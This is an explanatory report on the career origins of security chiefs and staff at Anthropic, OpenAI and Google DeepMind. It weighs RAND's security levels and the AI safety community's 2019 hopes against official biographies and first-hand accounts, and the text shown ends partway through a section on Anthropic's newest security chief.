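# Where frontier AI labs recruited their security leaders and teams

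## What lab security teams do and how a recruit's origin can be judged

Frontier AI labs, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, are companies that train AI models at or near the limit of current capability. Their security teams work to keep intruders and untrustworthy insiders away from the company's systems, data and buildings. A chief information security officer (CISO) usually leads the technical work. The common account is that the labs hired most of their security staff from large technology firms and government. Since about 2019, people who worry that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe have also hoped to supply some of these staff. Checking whether the common account is right, or whether that hope was met, requires knowing which jobs count as lab security and having a rule for saying where a person came from.

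### What a lab has to protect, and from whom

Model weights get the most attention. These are the numbers a model learns in training, and whoever copies them can run the model. RAND (2024), a US research organisation, explained why weights matter more than code or data. They are the product of all the expensive work that goes into a model, and RAND cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids those costs, as well as the developer's restrictions and monitoring. He still needs the model's architecture, which he may be able to infer from the weights, and enough computing power to run the model, which RAND put at less than half a cent for about 750 words.

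Research know-how is harder to contain than model weights. Weights come as a very large file, and a lab can watch for large files leaving, but an engineer can leave with an architecture in his head. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that training techniques are scattered across code, documents, messages and people's expertise, and that a brief conversation or a glimpsed screen can give some of them away. In AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), five people familiar with OpenAI's practices complained that the company kept most of its code in one repository, so anyone with access could read the details of projects unrelated to their own work. OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate, tightly controlled repositories, and that the shared one does not contain the weights.

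Lab security teams also protect users' data and offices. In October 2026, US federal agents charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room.

OpenAI describes its opponents as insiders, cybercriminals and nation-states. RAND counted 38 ways of stealing model weights, and a fair number involve no hacking, such as bribery, extortion, armed break-in and getting an agent hired. The experts RAND consulted disagreed about much else but generally agreed that insiders pose a significant risk. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors people had targeted it by seeking jobs under false identities.

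### The jobs in a security team

Most of the work is engineering. Anthropic's *Team Pillars*, a guide for job candidates, describes nine teams, seven of which build or harden systems. Application security engineers review designs before launch and run the program that pays outside hackers for reporting bugs. Infrastructure security covers cloud accounts and computing clusters. Developer security protects code from the time an engineer writes it until it runs, so that nobody can tamper with it. An identity team controls which people, and increasingly which AI agents, can access model weights, customer data and training data. Other teams write secure components for the rest of the company or work on operating systems and firmware. OpenAI's job posting *Security Engineer, Infrastructure Security* covers much the same range, from hardware up to the storage that holds weights and user data.

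The other two teams in Anthropic's guide do detection and response. They collect records of activity across the company's systems, look for signs of intrusion and take charge when something goes wrong. At Anthropic, this work also includes threat intelligence, the study of likely attackers and their methods.

Insider-threat work overlaps with detection but needs different people. Anthropic has advertised for an investigator with expertise in "both human and technical investigations" who would work with the legal and personnel departments as well as with engineers. OpenAI has advertised a dedicated post, *Security Engineer, Insider Threat Detection & Response*.

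Compliance staff show that the company's protections meet outside standards, such as the US government's rules for cloud services. IT staff manage laptops, accounts and software updates. This work matters a lot because attackers often get in through outdated software.

Physical security is a separate specialty. Anthropic advertised for a *Security Development Project Specialist* to assess possible office sites and work with architects on access control. The same part of its security department also handles people's safety, under a post advertised as *Head of Protective Services*.

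An engineer who hardens operating systems and a manager of bodyguards rarely have the same career background, so the answer to where the labs recruited depends partly on which security jobs one counts. Including physical security and insider investigations will probably raise the share of former police and intelligence officers.

### Neighbouring work that news reports mix in

Some staff with "security" or "intelligence" in their job titles protect the public rather than the lab, by watching for customers who misuse its models for fraud or terrorism, for example. OpenAI puts them in a separate Intelligence and Investigations team, and advertised a post there in *Technical Abuse Investigator*. But OpenAI also has a Threat Intelligence team, inside Security, that pursues both people trying to break into the company and people misusing its models. It seems fair to count that team's staff, since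 they do defend the lab.

Security products and services are another field close to lab security, but they protect other people's systems. The careers charity 80,000 Hours recounts in *AI security* that in April 2026 Anthropic delayed the release of a model called Mythos because of its skill at finding software vulnerabilities, and began working with partners to scan and repair critical infrastructure.

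National-security policy roles are the easiest to confuse with jobs on a lab's security team. Constantin names four former officials or politicians in an article on labs hiring from US intelligence. Aristedes Mahairas, an FBI veteran of nearly 24 years, runs corporate security at OpenAI. Paul Nakasone, a retired general who once led the National Security Agency (NSA), sits on OpenAI's board. Roy Blunt, a former senator, and David Cohen, twice deputy director of the CIA, belong to an advisory council at Anthropic. Only Mahairas works on a security team, so counting all four as security recruits would overstate the trend fourfold. The trend is still real, because the article also covers unnamed recruits from the CIA and other agencies, some of whom watch for internal risks at Anthropic.

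### The five security levels

How strong a security team a lab needs depends on which attackers it wants to keep out. RAND's 2024 report has a scale for this that the field now uses widely. Each level includes the protections of the levels below it.

- SL1 can probably stop amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random.
- SL2 can probably stop most professional but opportunistic attacks, such as a capable group's low-priority efforts.
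- SL3 can probably stop criminal syndicates and insiders, including disgruntled employees.
- SL4 can probably stop most standard operations by leading state hacking groups and intelligence agencies.
- SL5 could plausibly stop most of the top-priority operations of the most capable states.

RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet reach SL5. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues have since published a standard for it, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026).

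RAND attached staffing benchmarks to its security levels. At SL3, a lab should have at least two dozen security staff or 5 per cent of its headcount, whichever is larger. The team should have experience from several leading organisations, and at least one member should have defended against capable state attackers or worked on the attacking side. At SL4, the team should have about 100 people, at least ten of whom have that kind of experience in both attack and defence. People can get this experience in only a few places: intelligence agencies, armed forces, specialist security firms, and the few companies that states attack routinely. A lab that tried to meet these benchmarks would therefore recruit from government and big technology firms regardless of what anyone in AI safety did.

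### What the AI safety community expected in 2019

The AI safety community is the loose set of people and organisations working to prevent a catastrophe from advanced AI. Many have links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with one's money or career. In 2019 two staff members of Open Philanthropy, a foundation close to that movement, addressed its members directly. Zabel and Muehlhauser, in *Information security careers for GCR reduction*, argued that some of them should go into security. (GCR stands for global catastrophic risk.)

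Zabel and Muehlhauser reasoned that as AI improved, states and others would try harder to steal it. Successful theft would make it more likely that a malicious or careless group deployed a very powerful system first. It would also intensify races between developers and leave less time for safety checks. A member of a lab's security team could therefore do a lot of good if they did the job better than whoever would otherwise have had it. Zabel and Muehlhauser thought that people who had spent years thinking about AI risk might do it better, for instance by focusing more on state attackers.

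They also thought the ordinary job market would not meet the need. Open Philanthropy had been looking for a full-time security expert since February 2018 without success. Candidates and senior professionals kept telling them it was a "seller's market", with pay from six to seven figures.

This is weaker evidence about labs than it first appears, because a rich and famous lab offering a recognisable job has a much easier task. Open Philanthropy wanted one person to advise both the foundation and the groups it funded. Zabel and Muehlhauser said that this job had no standard title and little prestige in the profession. One reader replied that he had found hiring security consultants challenging only in the way that all hiring is.

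Zabel and Muehlhauser estimated demand for perhaps 3 to 15 security experts in roles focused on catastrophic risk, including biosecurity as well as AI. They thought it more likely than not that demand would exceed 25 within ten years, and "plausible" that it would exceed 75. By comparison, RAND's SL4 benchmark calls for about 100 people at a single company. The expectation therefore seems to have been that the community's members could fill part of a shortage and bring unusual motivation to the work, not that they would staff whole departments.

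Zabel and Muehlhauser's training advice complicates any later test of the expectation. Their best guess was that newcomers should train in a top industry team, at Google or another large technology company, or maybe in government, at the NSA or its British counterpart GCHQ. One reader reported that the post had prompted him to apply for a six-month rotation as a security engineer inside Google. Anyone who completed this training and then joined a lab would look exactly like a recruit from big tech or the intelligence services.

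Another reader suggested the opposite approach, persuading established security professionals to care about catastrophic risk. Later careers advice and training have moved in that direction. 80,000 Hours still describes a shortage of security experience within AI safety, but it now recommends the path mainly to people who already have that experience.

### Four ways to classify a recruit

In a hypothetical but plausible career, an engineer spends three years at the NSA and then six on Google's security staff. While at Google, she helps to organise a reading group on AI risk and attends effective altruism conferences. She then spends two years at a security start-up before joining a frontier lab.

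| Rule | What decides the class | Her class |
|---|---|---|
| Last employer | The organisation she worked for immediately before the lab | Security start-up |
| Longest employer | The organisation where she spent the most years before the lab | Large technology firm |
| Any government service | Any past job in government, the armed forces or an intelligence agency | Government |
| Any community tie | Documented involvement in the AI safety community before the lab hired her | AI safety community |

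All four answers are correct. A journalist writing about spies in Silicon Valley could use her as an example, and so could a careers adviser writing about the success of the 2019 post.

The last-employer rule is the easiest to apply, because companies often name a recruit's previous job when they announce an appointment. But a short last job can hide a long career elsewhere, as the start-up does here. The longest-employer rule is a better guide to where someone learned the work, though it requires a full employment history. Both rules put each person in exactly one class, so the shares add up to 100 per cent.

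Government service and community ties, by contrast, are yes-or-no facts, and one person can have both. Even if half of a team has served in government, any number of its members could have come from Google. Government service can also be hard to classify. A reader of the 2019 post recommended working for contractors such as Raytheon to get a security clearance, and someone who did that would have worked on government secrets without being a government employee.

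Community ties need the most care. Their date matters because people may well first meet the AI safety community after joining a lab. Even an earlier tie does not establish that the community made a difference. The hypothetical engineer might have joined the lab without the reading group, or the lab might have found someone just as good. Only evidence about her decision or the lab's could show that the community contributed. It is probably best to classify people by last employer and record government service and community ties alongside.

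A recruit's origin is hard to judge because most security staff publish no biography. They have decent reason not to, since RAND lists bribery and extortion among the methods attackers use. RAND interviewed eight senior security staff from frontier AI companies for its 2024 report, and some of the experts it consulted chose not to be named. Zabel and Muehlhauser wanted discreet recruits who could do confidential work for long periods, and such people are unlikely to document themselves online.

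An official biography, where one exists, is a company's account of a person's qualifications. It would include a job at Google but generally not years of comments on a forum about AI risk, especially if the person wrote under a pseudonym, and it cannot include details of classified work. Public records are therefore most reliable for identifying recruits from large technology firms and probably least reliable for identifying community ties, so a biography that mentions no such tie is only weak evidence that there was none.

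## First-hand accounts of how Anthropic's security team began

Company biographies rarely mention a person's involvement in the AI safety community, though people sometimes mention it themselves. A few people who did security work at Anthropic in its first years have described that work in talks, interviews and forum posts, mostly for audiences in or near effective altruism. One was there when the security team had no full-time members, and another led the team from April 2023.

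### Two part-timers in 2022

Jeffrey Ladish recalled in his talk *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* that in 2022 he and Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann were the company's only security staff, both part time. He described this as "a very nervous place to be emotionally". He gave the talk in February 2024 at an effective altruism conference in the San Francisco Bay Area.

Ladish was already a security professional when he came to Anthropic, though not from a famous employer. He had been a security engineer at Concur Technologies, a business software company, and then ran security at Reserve, a cryptocurrency company. He later founded a consultancy called Gordian, and writes on his website that he did his Anthropic work through it. He has also helped dozens of technology companies, philanthropic organisations and projects concerned with existential risk to set up secure systems.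 That work is close to the job Open Philanthropy had been struggling to fill since 2018, so at least one person had the right skills and interests for it.

He had also spent a couple of years studying catastrophic risks from nuclear weapons and biotechnology. According to his Stanford profile, *Jeffrey Ladish*, he helped a bioengineering group with research on dual-use technologies and co-organised a biosecurity summit in February 2020. This work ties him more to the wider movement concerned with global catastrophe than to AI safety in particular, but the two overlap so much that leaving him out would be pedantic.

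While at Anthropic, Ladish spent some of his time looking for more people to do this kind of work, which he called field-building. In 2022 he and Lennart Heim, a researcher in AI governance, published a forum post that explicitly followed up Zabel and Muehlhauser's 2019 appeal. In his author's note, Ladish, one of the two people on Anthropic's security team, added that the team was hiring. He had chosen security as a career independently, so the 2019 appeal may not have brought him to Anthropic.

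Ladish left in 2022 and now directs Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies how AI systems could be used for hacking and deception. In *AI Security with Jeffrey Ladish*, Filan (2024) introduced him as someone who had helped build Anthropic's security team. He is a clear example of a community recruit. He counts as an independent consultant when classified by last employer, and his published biographies include no job at a large technology firm or an intelligence agency.

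Mann is harder to classify because he was a founder filling a gap, and nobody recruited him to do security. Anthropic's founders had come from OpenAI, so the last-employer rule makes him the only person in the category for people from another frontier lab. 80,000 Hours thanked him for helpful discussions in *New 80,000 Hours career review*, a forum post about software engineering, but Anthropic already existed by then. He was trying to hire engineers at the time, so his contact with the careers charity is not evidence that he had ties to it before the job.

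### A third person with security duties

Ladish's count of two does not quite match another account from the same year. On 31 March 2022, Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, interviewed Nova DasSarma, Anthropic's lead systems architect. He told listeners that she was responsible for Anthropic's information and computer security as well as its computing systems.

DasSarma emphasized her computing work, describing her role as "more on the infrastructure end". Much of her job was to make very large experiments possible. When she listed the posts Anthropic wanted to fill, she said she was leading the infrastructure side and called security "very, very related". The most likely explanation is that Ladish counted people assigned to a security team, while DasSarma did security as part of another job. They may also have had different months in mind. Either way, Anthropic was probably doing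 a bit more security work than "two part-timers" suggests.

DasSarma is the only one of these early staff who explained how she got the job. A friend at Mila, an AI research institute, was discussing research with an Anthropic employee, who mentioned that the company needed help with infrastructure. The friend suggested DasSarma. She had studied information systems, administered computers for university research teams and worked at several start-ups, so under the last-employer rule she would count as a recruit from a small technology company.

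She also explained why she wanted it. In high school she had read LessWrong, a forum that hosted much of the early discussion of AI risk. She drifted away from the subject until she returned to the Bay Area and found people talking about it. She chose Anthropic in particular partly because she thought a shortage of infrastructure was holding safety research back. She also co-founded Hofvarpnir Studios, a non-profit that was building a computing cluster for academic safety researchers and bought its first equipment with effective altruism money.

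Her account is better evidence that the community contributed than a forum profile or conference attendance would be, because it concerns her decision. The community's ideas helped make Anthropic attractive to her, but the introduction came through a friend in machine learning, and she mentioned no careers adviser or training course. If the talent pipeline means organised advice, training and introductions, her account mostly shows informal influence instead.

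### Jason Clinton's career at Google

The team got a full-time leader in April 2023, when Jason Clinton joined as chief information security officer. He seems to have been the first person to hold that title at Anthropic. He had spent more than a decade at Google, where he worked on ChromeOS and Android Pay and finally led Chrome infrastructure security. This career history comes from an official biography published by OASIS (2025), a standards organisation, when he stood for its board. The biography is a candidate's account of himself, but his career is easy to check against other sources.

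Clinton had held that last job, the most relevant one here, for three years by early 2023. His team defended against insiders and advanced persistent threats, which are skilled groups, often working for states, that break into a network and stay there. His arrival presumably gave Anthropic the experience with state attackers that RAND's SL3 benchmark calls for.

At Anthropic he took on detection and response, compliance, physical security, security engineering and IT. Nine months into the job, he was one of three senior leaders reporting to the chief executive, Dario Amodei. In VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*, he estimated that he spent almost half his time thinking about how to protect the file containing the model weights. He said Anthropic worried less about losing valuable intellectual property than about powerful technology reaching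 people who would misuse it.

Zabel and Muehlhauser had hoped for a security chief with roughly these priorities. His job at Google had also involved worrying about state attackers, so the priorities didn't necessarily come from his involvement in effective altruism.

### Clinton's ties to effective altruism

While still at Google, Clinton was "earning to give", the effective altruism term for taking a well-paid job to donate much of the income. His first recorded contribution to the Effective Altruism Forum was an argument about whether people who were earning to give should stop.

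The 80,000 Hours post on software engineering had advised that working directly on an important problem would probably do more good than earning to give. It named Anthropic as an example of a place to work and listed security among a few specialisms worth acquiring. Clinton objected on Reddit. He wrote that he was good at his job and open to leaving it, but that small organisations were often badly run and might not last. He would want at least five hours with a founder before accepting an offer, which he thought no founder with hundreds of applicants could spare.

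Someone copied his comment to the forum, and Clinton joined the discussion there. He said he had read the forum for a long time without posting, and had met another participant at a picnic in San Francisco the year before. He had also given a Facebook group for security people in effective altruism an hour's training on how to build a security team remotely. All this happened before Anthropic hired him, so he had a community tie even on a strict reading of the rule.

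He also gave rough estimates, which he said were intuition, not data. A top performer who stayed at a large technology firm had a 40 to 60 per cent chance of being able to donate more than $1 million a year in the last ten years of their career. An early effective altruist start-up had about a 20 per cent chance of surviving five years and doing effective work. Somebody who left the firm to join such a start-up and returned two years later, after it failed, would lose about $2 million in lifetime earnings.

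One forum member replied that it was far from obvious that someone with Clinton's skills should do anything other than keep earning money and donating it. Another argued that Clinton was a "customer" of the movement's talent pipeline, and that people should try to give him what he wanted before telling him he was wrong to want it.

He later took the kind of job he had been sceptical about, though Anthropic was not much like the fragile start-ups in his calculation. 80,000 Hours had noted in the same post that the leading labs paid about as well as large technology firms, which removed one of his main objections. There seems to be no public account of how he and Anthropic found each other. He may have heard of the job through friends in effective altruism, or a recruiter may have noticed that he ran a security team at Google.

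### The security book club

Shortly before joining Anthropic in April 2023, Clinton announced on the forum that he would run a security book club, which first met on 1 April. He still introduced himself as the leader of Chrome's infrastructure security team. He wrote that effective altruists had become acutely aware of how few skilled security people were available to them, and that he wanted to do something about it.

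The book was *Building Secure & Reliable Systems*, in which Google's engineers explain how the company protects itself. Clinton planned about eleven one-hour video meetings, one every two weeks, each covering two chapters that he estimated would take one to two hours to read. People in the United States, Britain and Australia had already signed up. The club was for anyone who considered themselves "EA-aligned", and the sign-up form asked about technical background and involvement in effective altruism. The discussions were to cover all the movement's causes, so the club was not specifically about protecting AI labs.

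Clinton also wanted people with about three years' experience engineering real systems. When a reader asked which parts of the job would be beyond a recent graduate, he replied, "Unfortunately, all of it."

Clinton based the plan on how he had staffed his own team at Google. Some members had come from security, but others were strong general software engineers interested in security, whom he had retrained over 18 months. They spent the first five months reading this book. They also practised what they read and sat in on security reviews. Clinton reported that the method had worked but gave no numbers.

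He acknowledged that the club alone would not be enough for a career change. Members would learn the theory from just over a quarter of the Google programme in their spare time, and would have to arrange the practice themselves. The club could still give an experienced engineer a useful push, and it would cost very little.

There is little evidence of what the members did next. Ladish praised the group in his 2024 talk as a way to train security engineers, but did not say how many people finished or whether any found security jobs. Two readers asked in the original thread how the first round had gone, and nobody answered.

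Wim van der Schoot is one plausible example of the pipeline. Clinton thanked him for the impetus to organise the book club, and the AI Security Forum, a group that brings together specialists in AI, security and policy, has since listed him as a security engineer at Anthropic. Clinton is on the same list. The club may have led to the job, but van der Schoot may already have been well qualified or have got the job some other way.

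### A Google recruit and a community recruit

Clinton resembles the hypothetical engineer who counted as a different kind of recruit under each rule. His last employer before Anthropic was Google, which was very probably also his longest, since he spent 11 of his roughly 24 working years there. He therefore counts as a recruit from a large technology firm under both the last-employer and longest-employer rules. His official biography includes no government service. Anyone counting community ties would also have to include him because of his donations, forum comments and training session, even without the book club.

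A count by last employer would therefore miss the ties to effective altruism of the person who built up Anthropic's security team. A count by community ties could mislead more badly, if readers took it to mean that the community had found him, trained him or persuaded him to go. Google trained him, and Anthropic would have had good reason to want him even if he had never heard of effective altruism. The community may have influenced where he took that training, as it did with DasSarma, but the only evidence for this is the sequence of events, whereas there is a statement about its influence on her.

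### From two people to a few dozen

Ladish told his audience that by February 2024 Anthropic's security team had grown to a few dozen people under Clinton and was due to double soon. That was a lot for a company of about 300 employees. It was probably enough to meet RAND's staffing benchmark for SL3, but even after doubling, the team might well have fallen short of the SL4 benchmark. Ladish guessed that most labs' actual protection was between SL2 and SL3.

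Ladish's earlier headcount is more reliable than his later one. He was on the team in 2022 and would probably remember correctly that it had two people. The later figure is a round number he gave two years after leaving, and he added a note to the published talk saying that his comments on Anthropic reflected an outsider's understanding. A few months before the talk, VentureBeat had described Clinton's staff only as a "small team". The two descriptions are compatible if "small" can mean thirty or forty people, or if Ladish was including IT and physical security.

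Ladish didn't exaggerate the community's part, though he also had reasons to. He had worked to draw people into the field, he was addressing an audience he hoped would join it, and he used the team's growth as grounds for optimism. But he introduced Clinton by his experience at Google, and later said that most of the best defensive talent was inside technology companies, while governments had the best attackers.

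A bigger problem is that most of the few dozen have left no account. Someone who came from a bank or a cloud company and had no interest in effective altruism would have had little reason to speak at its conferences or post on its forum, so the people who did are a skewed sample. Ladish had left by 2024, Mann was a founder and DasSarma worked mainly on infrastructure. Even if all three had strong community ties, that would be very little evidence about the team Clinton hired.

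In March 2022 DasSarma said that experience with a large system was valuable in a security candidate, but that people from many backgrounds could do the work and a creative mindset mattered most. Clinton later told VentureBeat that AI security experts did not exist, so he was looking for the best security engineers who were willing to learn quickly. On that view, a good engineer could learn about AI risk after joining. Large technology firms employed far more engineers of this kind than the AI safety community, which had few.

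The opening for newcomers has since narrowed further. In *Securing the AI-Powered Future*, Clinton (2025) told a conference of technology managers that AI could now do much of the junior work in every function, including security engineering, compliance and IT, and that Anthropic was becoming less interested in hiring entry-level staff. Hill later reported, in *Anthropic Expands Security Team With CISO Hire From Netflix*, that Vitaly Gudanets had taken over as the company's top security executive and Clinton had become his deputy. Clinton (2026) still had the deputy title when he spoke at a conference in June 2026. But if his remark still describes Anthropic's hiring, a programme that teaches security to recent graduates would have a harder time there than in 2022. Retraining experienced engineers, as Clinton did at Google, looks more promising.

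## Official biographies of the security chiefs at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic

Clinton discussed his career plans on a public forum, which is unusual for a security executive. For most people who have led security at the three labs, the main sources are official biographies. Each is a paragraph on the website of a conference, university or investor, and the person or their employer usually supplies it. News reports of appointments mostly repeat the same facts. These sources show where someone worked, but they include few dates and rarely give the person's reasons for taking the job.

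| Lab | Security chief | Time in post | Previous employer |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Matt Knight | Joined in 2020, CISO from September 2024, in a different job by 2025 | Agitator, a start-up he co-founded |
| OpenAI | Dane Stuckey | From October 2024 | Palantir |
| Google DeepMind | Ben Laurie | From July 2016 | Google |
| Google DeepMind | Vijay Bolina | In post in May 2024 | Not public in his biography |
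| Google DeepMind | John "Four" Flynn | From May 2024 | Amazon |
| Anthropic | Jason Clinton | From April 2023, now deputy | Google |
| Anthropic | Vitaly Gudanets | Probably from late 2025 | Netflix |

Stuckey, Flynn and Gudanets most likely still hold these posts in December 2026. There seems to be no recent, dated confirmation for any of them, but also no sign of a successor. Gudanets's post is the least certain because a venture capital firm also lists him as a partner.

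### Matt Knight, OpenAI's first security hire

Knight joined OpenAI in 2020, when it was still a small research lab preparing to launch its language model GPT-3. He was its first security hire, according to Storyboard18's (2026) news report on his resignation. He had previously co-founded Agitator, a cybersecurity research and development start-up, and had an engineering degree from Dartmouth College, according to *Matt Knight*, a biography on the website of SANS, a security training institute. The biography dates from his time as head of security, when he also ran IT and privacy.

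Under the last-employer rule, Knight counts as a recruit from a security start-up. Ladish, one of Anthropic's first two security staff, also came from a tiny firm of his own. Two cases are weak evidence of a pattern, but a small lab has good reason to start with someone who can do most of the work themselves and look for an experienced department head later.

OpenAI hired Knight within about a year of Zabel and Muehlhauser's 2019 appeal. The job was close to the kind they had in mind, but there is no sign that the AI safety community filled it. That is unsurprising, because Zabel and Muehlhauser had advised newcomers to train in a top industry team first, and hardly anyone who started in 2019 could have been ready to run a lab's security in 2020.

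Sources disagree about Knight's final title. OpenAI promoted him to CISO in September 2024, shortly after its chief technology officer, Mira Murati, left. A month later it hired Stuckey to share the position, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Brings On Security Executive Dane Stuckey From Palantir* (2024). SecurityWeek's *Dane Stuckey Joins OpenAI as CISO* still called Knight "Head of Security". He probably had both titles. When he resigned on 26 January 2026, Storyboard18 called him vice president and CISO.

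Knight's final title at OpenAI was almost certainly vice president of security products. Fordham University's *Fireside Chat*, an announcement of a talk he gave in 2025, lists that as his current job and CISO and head of security as past roles. The page mistakenly gives the moderator, Jason Healey, the same OpenAI title, but it also explains Knight's change of role, describing his new mission as bringing AI-powered defences to the world. Storyboard18 reports a different title, but its account of his last years there fits the vice president title better. He had been leading security research and product development, which ended with the launch of Aardvark, an OpenAI project that uses AI to strengthen software defences.

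Knight had stopped being responsible for protecting OpenAI at least several months before he resigned. Stuckey had presumably been sole CISO since Knight changed jobs.

### Dane Stuckey's work before Palantir

Palantir is a data-analytics company that does much of its business with armed forces and intelligence agencies. Stuckey joined it in 2014, according to Digital Watch's *Dane Stuckey joins OpenAI as it boosts security for AI technologies*, and was its CISO for at least his last six years there. He seems to have been hands-on in the role. The Org's *Dane Stuckey*, a biography from that period, says he still went on call to investigate threats himself.

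The same biography is the best source on his earlier career. Before he joined Palantir full time, he worked in the "Commercial, Government, and Intelligence Community sectors". The Intelligence Community is the official name for a group of US agencies that includes the CIA and the NSA. A newer biography from Montana State University has nearly the same phrase. Neither includes an agency's name, a job title or a date.

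The newer version credits him with over 15 years of experience across the three sectors, which could include his years at Palantir, since Palantir has customers in those sectors. The older version places the work before Palantir. It doesn't specify whether he worked for the government or for a contractor, and he may not be free to say.

If he had a little over 15 years of experience when he joined OpenAI, he started working in about 2009, around five years before he joined Palantir. He spent some of those years in commercial work, so his government experience was probably short compared with his decade at Palantir, though he could still have learned a lot from it.

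Stuckey counts as a recruit from a large technology firm under both the last-employer and longest-employer rules. He probably also counts under the rule for any government service, subject to the caveat about contractors. Palantir fits awkwardly in the technology class because a security engineer there could spend ten years protecting systems that spies and soldiers use without ever working for the state. Someone arguing that labs recruit from the national-security world could fairly cite Stuckey.

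OpenAI also had a commercial reason to want someone with his background. Government customers have strict security requirements, and a former Palantir CISO would know them well whether or not he had ever thought about AI catastrophe. Fortune's *OpenAI is quietly pitching its products to the U.S. military* (2024) discussed his appointment alongside the company's military ambitions. Digital Watch noted that OpenAI had lifted its ban on selling to the military and suggested his experience could help as its work with the US Department of Defense grew. None of this shows why OpenAI chose him.

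Stuckey's own announcement mentioned compliance, protecting users, helping democratic institutions benefit from AI, and "the development of safe AGI for the world". AGI (artificial general intelligence) is AI that can learn and reason across many fields as people do. The phrase is weak evidence of a community tie, because developing safe AGI is OpenAI's stated mission and a new executive would probably mention it anyway.

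### Ben Laurie and Vijay Bolina at DeepMind

Google bought DeepMind, a London research lab, in 2014. In July 2016 Ben Laurie, a veteran Google software engineer, transferred within the corporate group to become DeepMind's head of security and transparency. He was a founding director of the Apache Software Foundation, which supports widely used open-source software, and a director of the Open Rights Group, which campaigns for digital rights in Britain.

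Transparency was probably at least as important a part of Laurie's title as security. Earlier that year, privacy campaigners had attacked DeepMind over an agreement that gave it access to many National Health Service patient records. Business Insider's *Google DeepMind has a new head of security* (2016) suggested that Laurie had probably joined to help with such partnerships. An anonymous person in the AI industry told the reporter that DeepMind wanted him "mostly for his integrity", and guessed that the appointment was for show.

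That guess is weak evidence, and Laurie had plenty of relevant expertise. He described security, cryptography, privacy and civil liberties as his passions. But DeepMind had only a little over 250 staff, and its public problem was getting people to trust it with their medical records. Nobody seems to have published a breakdown of his duties. It would be a stretch to treat him as an early equivalent of a CISO who worries mainly about the theft of model weights.

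Vijay Bolina was CISO by May 2024, when he, Knight and Clinton discussed AI and security on the podcast *Securing the Black Box* (de la Garza, Knight and colleagues, 2024). His SANS biography, *Vijay Bolina*, includes two computer science degrees and "senior leadership roles in the public and private sector", in which he helped organisations defend critical infrastructure and intellectual property against state attackers. It lists no earlier employers.

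"Public sector" probably means that Bolina once worked for a government, though a consultant with government clients might have used the same words. The biography therefore supports a tentative yes on government service but doesn't help in applying the last-employer rule. He seems to have had the experience against state attackers that RAND's staffing benchmarks require, whether or not he gained it in government.

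Bolina's duties at DeepMind also differed from those of most CISOs. He was building a research and engineering team to address safety, abuse, security and privacy risks in future AI systems. He also led research into basic cybersecurity problems that would have to be solved before general-purpose AI could be safe. Much of this work concerned how AI systems behave and how people might attack or misuse them, and less of it concerned protecting DeepMind's own network.

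### John Flynn

Flynn, whom colleagues call "Four", became DeepMind's vice president of security in May 2024, the same month the podcast with Bolina came out. There seems to be no public account of whether he replaced Bolina or became his manager.

Before joining DeepMind, he managed Google's security operations team from 2005 to 2011, according to SecurityWeek's *CISO Conversations*. He was then director of information security at Facebook, CISO at Uber and a CISO at Amazon. Any rule that classifies people by past employer puts him in the large-technology class. He returned to Google 13 years after leaving it when he joined DeepMind.

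Before going into security he volunteered in the Peace Corps, a US government agency that sends Americans to work on development projects abroad. Read literally, a rule that counts any government service would include him, which would be silly if the purpose is to find out where labs got people with experience of spies. A count of "former government" staff is worth little unless whoever made it explains how they treated such cases.

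Flynn is the only one of DeepMind's three chiefs who has explained at any length why he took the job. He told SecurityWeek that security work easily benefits an employer, but that work benefiting humanity at large is harder to find. Some years earlier, he had come to think that AI would affect all of society. He taught himself about it "obsessively", much of it in his spare time, and decided that he had to help make it secure and safe. He said that AGI was coming and that he would feel good about his contribution if he could make it "as safe as possible".

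This closely matches the reasoning that Zabel and Muehlhauser had hoped would draw people into the field. But Flynn attributed his decision to a lifelong wish to help people. He traced his interest in security to a love of computers and a childhood in violent places, including Liberia and Sri Lanka, and remembered tear gas in the playground and his school burning down. He mentioned no effective altruist group, careers adviser or forum. People can arrive at similar concerns independently, and by 2024 ordinary news outlets were covering the possible dangers of AI.

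He gave the interview about a year after he started, and by then he talked about AGI much as DeepMind does. He may have remembered his earlier motives accurately, or the job may have changed how he described them. His self-teaching before he joined does suggest that the interest was real.

### Google's central security organisation

A list of DeepMind's own security chiefs leaves out many of the people who protect it. DeepMind belongs to Google and uses its infrastructure, so staff elsewhere in Google presumably do much of the security work that OpenAI and Anthropic have to do themselves. This may be why Bolina could concentrate on research. No public document seems to explain how DeepMind and the rest of Google divide the work, so how much DeepMind relies on Google can only be inferred.

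Royal Hansen led Google's central privacy, safety and security team for several years. His official biography for the US Congress, *Royal Hansen, VP of Engineering, Google*, describes the team as the central engineering group behind the technology that keeps billions of people safe online. Its work includes detecting threats, countering abuse, and protecting identity and data. As of the biography's date, December 2025, Hansen was still a vice president at Google but no longer led the team. The biography does not name his successor.

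Hansen came to Google from finance, where he had held senior posts at American Express, Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley and Fidelity Investments. He protected the companies' systems, dealt with regulators and oversaw disaster recovery. His first job was at @stake, a cybersecurity start-up that Symantec later bought. He does not fit easily into the common account that labs recruited from large technology firms and government, though banks have decades of experience defending themselves against determined thieves. Google hired him to protect the whole company, and he was never DeepMind's own security chief.

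The arrangement with Google also makes team sizes hard to compare. DeepMind could be very well protected with a small security team of its own, whereas an independent lab with a team that size would be vulnerable. And if the people guarding DeepMind's model weights include engineers whom Google hired years ago to protect email and search, DeepMind did not need to recruit them, because they already worked for Google.

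### Vitaly Gudanets and the Lightspeed page

Gudanets took over from Clinton as Anthropic's CISO after nearly four years as CISO at Netflix. Before that he spent nearly 13 years at Google, where he rose to vice president of security engineering. Earlier, he held senior infrastructure and technology posts at Veritas, Symantec, SanDisk and Rainmaker Systems. He counts as a recruit from a large technology firm under both the last-employer rule (Netflix) and the longest-employer rule (Google).

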